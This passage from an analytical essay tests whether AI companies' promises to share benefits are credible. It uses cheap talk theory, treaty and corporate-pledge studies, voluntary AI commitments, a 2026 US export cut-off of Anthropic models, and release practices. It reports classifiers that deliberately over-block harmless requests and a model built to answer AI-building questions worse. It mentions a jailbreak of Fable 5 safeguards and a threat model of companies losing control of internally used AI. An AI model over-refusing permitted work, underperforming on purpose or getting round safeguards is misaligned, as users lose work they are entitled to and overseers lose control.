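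They also discussed organisations that answer criticism by promising reform. They thought this only a partial solution, because an organisation that says its proper structure will come later undermines its present one. A promise to share AI's benefits once the technology is finished has the same weakness, since it gives people reason to ask why one company should hold the technology until then.

### What free words can convey

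A careful listener can learn something from a promise even when the speaker gives up nothing to make it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and can send any message, even a false one, without expense or penalty. The receiver then acts. Economists call this *cheap talk*. How much it can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests match.

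Suppose a regulator must decide how much freedom to give an AI developer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best choice for the public equals the developer's reliability, which only the developer knows. The regulator considers every value equally likely. The developer always wants 10 points more freedom than its reliability warrants. Exact reports will not work, because a developer at 50 would report 60, the regulator would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then report 70.

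A cruder report can work. The developer says "low" if its reliability is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Developers below 30 prefer 15 and those above 30 prefer 65, so none of them gains by lying. This two-word report reduces the regulator's average squared error from 833 to 308.

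No third message can survive in this example. If the scale has length 1 and the two parties' ideal choices differ by b, the number of distinct messages N must satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1

The developer could credibly send up to seven distinct messages if it wanted only one extra point, but the regulator would learn nothing from its messages if it wanted 25 or more.

A promise that every developer would make, whatever its plans, is uninformative. "AI should benefit everyone" is close to being such a promise. A sincere company cannot prove its sincerity by saying something an insincere one would say just as readily. OpenAI's old pledge to step aside for a safety-conscious rival was more informative, because a company determined to stay ahead would hesitate to make it.

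### Power that survives a reform

Even a precise promise that a company keeps may change little. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2008) explains how. It distinguishes formal power, which comes from rules about who decides, from informal power, which a group gains by spending on things like lobbying, bribery or armed force.

In the simplest version of their model, a small elite and the citizens compete over economic policy, and the elite's chance of winning depends on how far its informal power exceeds the citizens' total power. Democratisation adds a fixed amount, η, to the citizens' power. Before the reform, the elite spent until another dollar raised its chance of winning by just enough to be worth spending. After the reform, it reaches that point only when it has added η to its own power, which returns its chance of winning to what it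 was before but leaves it poorer by the extra amount it spent. One of their examples is the American South, where planters lost their slaves after the Civil War but kept a low-wage plantation economy, partly by stopping Black citizens from voting.

The offset is complete only if the elite is small enough, and stands to gain enough, for its members to keep contributing. If the reform also makes informal power more expensive or limits how much of it money can buy, the citizens gain. An elite can offset a reform without being cynical. A company that sincerely believes it is the safest holder of advanced AI has good reason to spend heavily on persuading a new public assembly to agree. It would probably also write the assembly's briefings and choose which test results to disclose. The number of seats that outsiders hold is therefore a poor indicator of real distribution. A better one is how often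 they decide against the company and the decision stands.

### Human rights treaties

Guatemala had ratified all six core United Nations human rights treaties by 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether such cases were typical, using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's yearly record of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, mainly from US State Department reports. They compared these scores with the number of treaties the state had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to which its citizens belonged. They controlled for past repression, income, trade, democracy and population.

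States with more treaties repressed more, and states with more NGO memberships repressed less. The table shows the model's estimated probability that an otherwise average state practised widespread repression, which is the midpoint of the scale.

| Type of state | Links to international NGOs | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |
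| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |

The result for treaties is less certain than the table suggests. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the result for NGOs held up. They also could not tell whether ratification gave governments cover for more repression or governments that were already becoming more repressive happened to ratify. The evidence that ratification did harm is much weaker than the evidence that it did not help on average.

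Monitors might also have started to look harder at states that ratified. To check, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui drew a random sample of 15 states and compared the State Department's sections on torture three years before and three years after each ratified the convention against torture. They found no systematic increase in reporting, although in their figures the later section was longer in 11 of the 14 states that had ratified. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter, which made later records look worse than they were. After he corrected for this, states that had ratified the torture convention had better records than those that had not.

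Empty promises can also become useful later. A government that has endorsed human rights finds it harder to dismiss criticism as interference in its domestic affairs. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's study of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement between Western and communist countries. Thomas found that opponents of socialist governments used its commitments to press for political change. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's statistics support this argument only indirectly, because they expected NGOs to reduce repression whether or not a state had ratified a treaty. Beth Simmons gave more direct evidence in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people had a reason to invoke them and some means of doing so, such as courts. A vague promise about AI could gain force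 in the same way, but only if people organise around it and have somewhere to take a complaint.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. More than 180 chief executives committed to "deliver value to all stakeholders", including workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked the companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Only one of the 48 that replied named its board of directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita argued in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020) that a chief executive who intended to change a company's purpose would at least have consulted the board.

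In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined documents from more than 130 US public companies that had joined the Roundtable's statement, covering almost two years after its publication. Many of the companies updated their governance guidelines, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of stakeholders. Most proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, did not mention the Roundtable's statement. Directors' pay remained closely tied to shareholder value.

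Meyer and Rowan described organisations that change their formal rules but not their daily work. Here the formal rules did not change either, so cheap talk fits these findings better. Fortune (2021) quoted Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, who thought the commitment was too generic to benefit stakeholders.

The signatories had a reasonable answer, because the Roundtable had introduced the statement by explaining that its older, shareholder-first wording no longer described how chief executives ran their companies. If the new statement only described existing practice, companies that changed nothing broke no promise, but they also hadn't promised to do more for stakeholders. Governance documents are also an imperfect measure, since a company can raise wages or avoid layoffs without rewriting its guidelines.

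Shareholders tried to use the statement as activists had used human rights treaties, but no outside body would enforce it. They submitted more than 40 proposals about putting it into practice. Most of the companies replied that joining the statement did not require the proposed changes, and none accepted that it required any.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also think such statements can do harm. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, they called reliance on corporate leaders to protect stakeholders "substantially counterproductive" (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021). In a newspaper article that year, they suggested that one motive for stakeholder rhetoric might be to relieve pressure for regulation (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021). Edelman's theory predicts that the rhetoric will relieve this pressure even if executives don't intend it to. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe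 the laws that legislators would have passed if the chief executives had not made these statements.

### AI companies' voluntary commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

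The average was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These scores measure disclosure, so they can be too harsh or too generous. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company that kept the others without disclosing it would score zero on them. But companies that make no images or audio still received credit for watermarking them. Meta received a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they may have done so without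 the commitment because these reports also serve as marketing.

Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights from theft. The paper gives their average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir has a zero in one list and full marks in the table of scores. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure could weaken security.

This commitment also conflicts with the promises of shared benefit, because a company that secured its weights perfectly would keep capability to itself, though for a good safety reason. No indicator measures whether anyone else gained the ability to build a frontier model. The closest indicator to sharing control covers sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute assess their models directly. Such testing gives the government knowledge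 but not, by itself, a veto. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. A company could therefore score highly even if it shares capability in name only.

The wording of the commitments gave companies a lot of latitude. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company with less powerful models had promised almost nothing about them. The version that eight more companies signed in September set the threshold at each signatory's own best model instead. Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

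At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments, and safety frameworks from companies followed. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The summit did lead to new formal documents, which the Roundtable's statement had not, but they fell well short of the criteria. The study graded only what companies wrote, so it does not show how closely they followed it.

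A more specific promise made it easier to detect a failure. In July 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team responsible, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had never published a schedule for the 20%, so it could have argued that most of the compute was still to come. But reporters and former employees had a figure they could check within a year, which the promise that AI "benefits all of humanity" has never given them.

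### What makes a promise informative

A promise conveys more when making it would be expensive for a company that does not intend to keep it. Suppose that being believed is worth $50 million to a company, through easier recruitment and lighter regulation. It deposits $100 million with a trustee, who will give the money away if the company breaks its promise. A company that intends to keep the promise might see a 10% chance of losing the deposit by accident, at an expected cost of $10 million. A company that intends to break it might see a 90% chance, at an expected cost of $90 million. Only the first company gains by making the deposit. In general, a costly signal separates the two if

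cost to a keeper < value of being believed < cost to a breaker

A large expense doesn't by itself show that a company intends to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI spends enormous sums on compute, but a company that wanted to dominate the industry would buy the same chips. Giving chips outright to an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence, because a company bent on dominance would be much more reluctant to do this than one that intended to share.

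The deposit works only if the trustee can tell whether the company has broken its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also suggest tailoring commitments to each company's role and having companies report, perhaps six months later, what they did about each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, though the company still chooses what to put on it.

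Someone outside the company must also have the power to act on the evidence. The UN treaty committees can collect reports but cannot punish a government, and nobody had the job of monitoring the White House commitments. An enforcer needs information the company does not select, and enough independence to resist the lobbying that Acemoglu and Robinson would expect.

A promise is worth less if its maker can cancel it alone. OpenAI was able to change its cap on investors' profits after years of presenting it as a safeguard. Volvo, by contrast, could not have regained exclusive control of the three-point seat belt once its rivals had learned to make it. But an irreversible promise to share a technology still binds the company if the technology turns out to be dangerous. A company could deal with this by letting an outside body suspend the promise under conditions set in advance.

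Altman's statement that key decisions about AI should "not just" be made by AI labs meets none of these conditions. It would become informative if OpenAI named one such decision, gave a specific body the final say over it, and accepted a penalty for ignoring that body's ruling.

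## Wide use of AI services that can be withdrawn

AI companies have come closer to keeping their promises about use than any others they have made. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and most of them pay nothing. But users have little say over how the service works or whether it continues. Tracing a single request from a user to the provider's servers shows who controls these things.

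### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer in Toronto wants Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to find an error in some code. She types her request into a tool that her employer built. The tool sends it to Anthropic, directly or through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic's servers check that the account is valid and has allowance left. Then classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests, scan the text. If they flag it as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Otherwise Fable 5 answers, and the classifiers check its output too.

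| Party | What it can see | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | Her request and the answer | Whether to ask, and what to do with the answer |
| Her employer | Both, if its tool records them | Which staff may use the tool, and which model it calls |
| The cloud platform, if there is one | At least the account and how much it uses | Whether to offer the model, and on what terms |
| Anthropic | The request and the answer | Price, usage limits, countries served, what the classifiers block, when the model is withdrawn |
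| The US government | Malicious activity that Anthropic reports | Whether foreigners may use the model |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, because a wide safety margin lets fewer dangerous ones through. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Both measures have a clear safety purpose, but they mean the programmer cannot keep her request private or be sure that Fable 5 will answer it. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else could read her requests, charge for them or refuse them. However, she would need suitable hardware, and the model would be some months behind the best ones.

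### Who uses AI and what they pay

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, which produces things like text, images and code. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on its own products and adjusts for differences between countries in devices, internet access and population. The measure counts people who tried a chatbot once the same as people who use one all day. The table's last row comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next report.

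| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Wide use of AI in a country does not mean that the country can build frontier models. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of use, at 70%, but it has never produced a frontier model. The United States, which has produced all the recent ones, ranked 21st, at 31%.

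Whether poorer countries are catching up depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points keeps widening, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since the first half of 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that the adoption gap was closing, citing the rise of countries such as Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica in a ranking of ChatGPT messages per person. This is weak evidence because a country can climb a ranking while falling further behind the leaders. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a better measure, the growth in weekly users since July 2023, and finds the fastest growth in less developed countries. But those countries probably started with very few users, and the figures leave out places where ChatGPT does not operate.

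Use of Anthropic's Claude has become slightly more concentrated among countries. When Anthropic (2026) added up every country's use per person, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of the total, up from 45% in its previous report. Anthropic had earlier found that 1% higher income per person went with 0.7% higher use. At that rate, people in a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries.

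Internet access explains much of the difference in AI use between North and South. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people who are online, the North's rate of AI use is about 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times among the whole population. But people in the leading countries also get more out of the models. OpenAI measured how much text its models generate while reasoning through hard questions, and found that people in leading countries use three times as much as people in lagging ones.

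Price has become a smaller obstacle to basic use. ChatGPT has a free plan, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI offers a more limited subscription, ChatGPT Go, for about $5 a month in India. That is a quarter of what the Plus subscription cost everywhere in January 2025. Only about 5% of users pay. OpenAI plans to make roughly $110 billion from the others by 2030, probably in large part through advertising. Users outside rich countries are worth much less to advertisers. Pinterest, for example, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere. Free access in poorer countries may therefore depend on how long OpenAI is willing to subsidise it.

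### The case for use on these terms

People want help translating a letter, understanding a contract or fixing a program, and an AI service can provide it on an ordinary phone. Very few want to train a frontier model. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI also found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That analysis left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, so it is weak evidence about those who gave up early, but it suggests that many users find the service worth returning to.

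People would also keep some of what they gain from an AI service after losing access to it. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, a site for storing software, 380 million times, 78% more than a year earlier. They also started 45% more projects. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, links the increase to AI coding tools, which non-programmers now use too. A program someone wrote with Claude's help will keep running if Anthropic closes their account, unless the program itself relies on Claude.

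Central control also has safety advantages. When Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases and applied it to every user. Anthropic could not have done this for copies that people had already downloaded. If users can also switch easily between competing providers, renting access may suit most of them better than owning a weaker model.

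### What the contracts allow

The contracts limit how far customers can use the services to build their own AI capability. The OpenAI terms of use that took effect in December 2024 forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Training a model on the answers of a stronger one, known as distillation, is a cheap way to copy some of its abilities. The companies have both a commercial reason to prevent this and a safety reason, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

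Fable 5 had a comparable built-in limit. At launch, it gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers could therefore use one of the world's most capable models for many kinds of work, but it gave them less help with building such models themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it did not support. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries.

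OpenAI's terms let it suspend an account if the customer breaks the rules, if the law requires it, or if the customer's use could harm OpenAI or anyone else. OpenAI decides whether these conditions apply, and a customer who disagrees can appeal to OpenAI. The company promises advance notice and a refund of prepaid fees if it discontinues a service. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but no contract can oblige a provider to disobey its government.

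### Many users and few providers

The Decoder's objection that Altman's principles offer many users but not many providers also applies to how OpenAI describes its success. In its June 2026 usage study, the company presents ChatGPT's growth as evidence of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". That same month, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI wanted its services to be "accessible, abundant and available" in Western democracies and allied countries, but a service with a single owner could be all three.

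The Decoder also questioned how decisions about AI could become democratic while AI companies spend millions on lobbying. OpenAI defends its spending by arguing that powerful AI on a large scale requires huge amounts of compute, which also implies that the number of providers will stay small. Within days of Lehane's remarks, the US government showed how much having so few providers can matter.

### The cut-off of June 2026

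Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems, as an earlier Mythos model had been in April. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up government vetting of advanced models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that participation was voluntary.

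On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export control directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

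Officials and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable 5, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. Someone close to Anthropic replied that in their first call, officials gave no details and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known.

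Anthropic later tested the technique's most worrying result, code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites *New York Times* reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Anthropic's position on the technical danger is therefore better supported, but there is not enough public evidence to judge how well it responded to the first warnings.

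Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by publicising how dangerous Mythos was.

US allies got no exemption. Britain's government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access without notice, though it also describes ENISA's access as still under negotiation a few days earlier. The EU negotiated with the White House to regain access. The European Commission's first objection was that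 the order discriminated against Europeans, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, also reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, similarly warned about over-reliance. Canada had received access to Mythos earlier that month. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" rise in enquiries, and several governments renewed their interest in building their own AI.

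Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the order singled out foreigners because of limits in US law, not hostility to Europe. He disagrees with the many European politicians who called it a "kill switch" aimed at them. The administration reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, including Americans, but it had no obvious legal power to force this because US law does not provide for recalling AI software. Export controls were available at once, but they apply only to foreigners. Christakis still considers nationality a poor safety filter, since it stopped a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. His explanation fits the facts better than the kill-switch theory, but Europeans still lost access, even if nobody meant to target them.

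The Commerce Department let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from the department's letter. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

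When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions. Anthropic first let most subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. It later extended access for paying subscribers to 12 July.

### The provider's own dependence

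Anthropic could not sell its best models for 18 days and did not know when sales could resume. It had recently been valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who help develop those models, so a lasting ban would have threatened the company's ability to build its next models as well as its sales.

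OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners and delayed their full release until July at the government's request, without a public order. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Both companies still had the trained models and knew how to make them, but they could not decide on their own who could use the models.

This makes it harder to count who has control. The government already had power over exports before June, so the order mostly revealed control that users had overlooked. The agreement of 30 June gave the government a new role in the protocols for Anthropic's future models. That is a form of shared control, and Anthropic wants government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But neither users nor the allied governments that had lost access gained a say.

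### A cut-off test

The events of June suggest an indicator that anyone who depends on an AI service can apply. It consists of four questions:

- Who can end access?
- How much notice would they have to give?
- Which functions would stop?
- How long would a replacement take, and what would it cost?

Take an imaginary Danish company that writes software for hospitals. Fable 5 reviews the code of its 40 developers and saves each of them half an hour a day. At €60 an hour, that is worth €1,200 per working day. An assistant running on Opus 4.8 answers customers' questions and saves another €800. The cost of a cut-off is

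cost = (working days without the function × its daily value) + cost of switching

Switching takes more than changing a setting. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls the model, including tools that update to the newest version automatically, and to check whether customers or regulators require new tests of the replacement. The times and switching costs below are invented to illustrate why the company should ask the questions about more than one kind of cut-off.

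| What disappears | Who could cause it | What stops | Replacement | Working days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, the US government | Code review | Opus 4.8 | 5 | €6,000 + €10,000 = €16,000 |
| All Anthropic models | Anthropic, the US government | Both functions | An OpenAI model | 10 | €20,000 + €25,000 = €45,000 |
| All models from US companies | The US government | Both functions | An open-weight model on European servers | 60 | €120,000 + €180,000 = €300,000 |

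The company should assume it will get no notice in any of these cases, since Anthropic's customers had none in June. The bottom row is the most informative when measured over several years. If its cost falls because good models become available from independent developers in other countries, that is evidence that AI capability is really being distributed. If the cost rises as the company builds more of its work on American services, the distribution is only nominal, even if many people use AI.

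The top row alone can make a company look safer than it is. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued during the shutdown that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 for most tasks and open models were only months behind. That was probably right for a short ban on one company's models. But the US government can restrict GPT-5.5 too, so having five American suppliers offers much less protection than it seems to. The costs observed in June may also understate those of a permanent cut-off, since customers who expect a model back within weeks have little reason to replace it.

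A good result does not prove capability either. A business that can switch between several providers in an afternoon is well protected from each of them, but it may be no more able to build a model than before. The test measures how much power others have over a user. It does not measure how likely they are to use that power, so a large potential loss may matter little if a cut-off is very unlikely.

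Organisations that barely use AI will do best on the test because they have almost nothing to lose. AI Frontiers noted that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration, which protected them in June but is little evidence that they hold capability. To avoid rewarding low use, the test should compare what different organisations would pay to replace the same function, rather than their total bills.

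## Which models are released, to whom and how late

A cut-off only affects people who already have access to a model. Developers also decide who gets access and how long everyone else has to wait. The *release lag* is the time between one party having a level of capability and another party getting it. A model's release can stop at any of four steps.

| Step | Who can use the model | What outsiders gain | What the developer keeps |
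|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Whatever results the developer publishes | Everything else, sometimes including the fact that the model exists |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer approves | Early use, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The weights, and the choice of partners |
| Paid public service | Paying customers in the countries served | Use, except on blocked subjects | The weights, the training methods and the version without the blocks |
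| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Use, and the ability to run and change the model | Usually the training data and methods, and the compute to build the next model |

### Models that stay inside the company

The public can read two mathematical proofs from late 2026 but cannot use the models that found them. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument. A month earlier the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The start-up's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider.

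These results show that Anthropic has models it does not sell, and that at least one outside company has used one. They don't show how much better those models are than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic sells to everyone. A developer can also get a striking result from an ordinary model by running it longer or guiding it well.

Other developers hold models back too. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's o3 to its announcement on 20 December 2024, but customers could not use it through the API until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Sometimes the wait is short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before their November release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

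*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that companies will use the most advanced systems themselves before anyone else does, and that this internal use seemed to be ungoverned. It described two dangers. A company might put a system with harmful goals to work on AI research and lose control of it, or it might use its systems to gather power without anyone outside noticing. The report relied on reasoning, scenarios and comparisons with other industries, so it could not establish how likely either danger was. The mathematical results support its premise that the strongest systems appear inside companies first, but they are not evidence of either danger.

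Internal use matters most for concentration when a model helps to build its successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes staff using Mythos 5 to investigate ways of steering a new model and to strengthen an evaluation system. In June, Anthropic still judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research. By the autumn, METR thought AI was speeding up the company's progress considerably, so a few months of exclusive use had become more valuable.

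### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

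Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

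Anthropic chose the recipients. It explained its criteria more fully in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

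These are sensible criteria for preventing harm, but they favour large organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the companies that own most of the world's AI compute, were in the first group. They would have met the criteria without any favouritism from Anthropic, because billions of people use their software. The partners gained only early use of the model, not the means to build one.

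By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos. The spike fits Anthropic's account, though some of those flaws would have been found anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

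### One model, two versions

Anthropic soon lifted the restriction on most of the model's abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. On 9 June it put Fable 5 on sale and let Glasswing partners upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the older Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

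Users differ widely around that average. Someone drafting contracts would rarely notice the blocks, but at launch a biologist got answers from Opus 4.8 to most questions about biology and chemistry.

Outsiders had little warning of the release. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later it described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Both statements could be accurate, because Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months. But the first announcement did not specify a test the safeguards had to pass, so nobody could have used the announcement to predict when the restriction would end.

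Access to the less restricted version then widened in stages. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its product for scanning code and started a $35 million fund for open-source security, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. By October security professionals could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels:

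- Defense Access is for people who protect systems, including individuals with a government identity document. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, with up to 75 users each.
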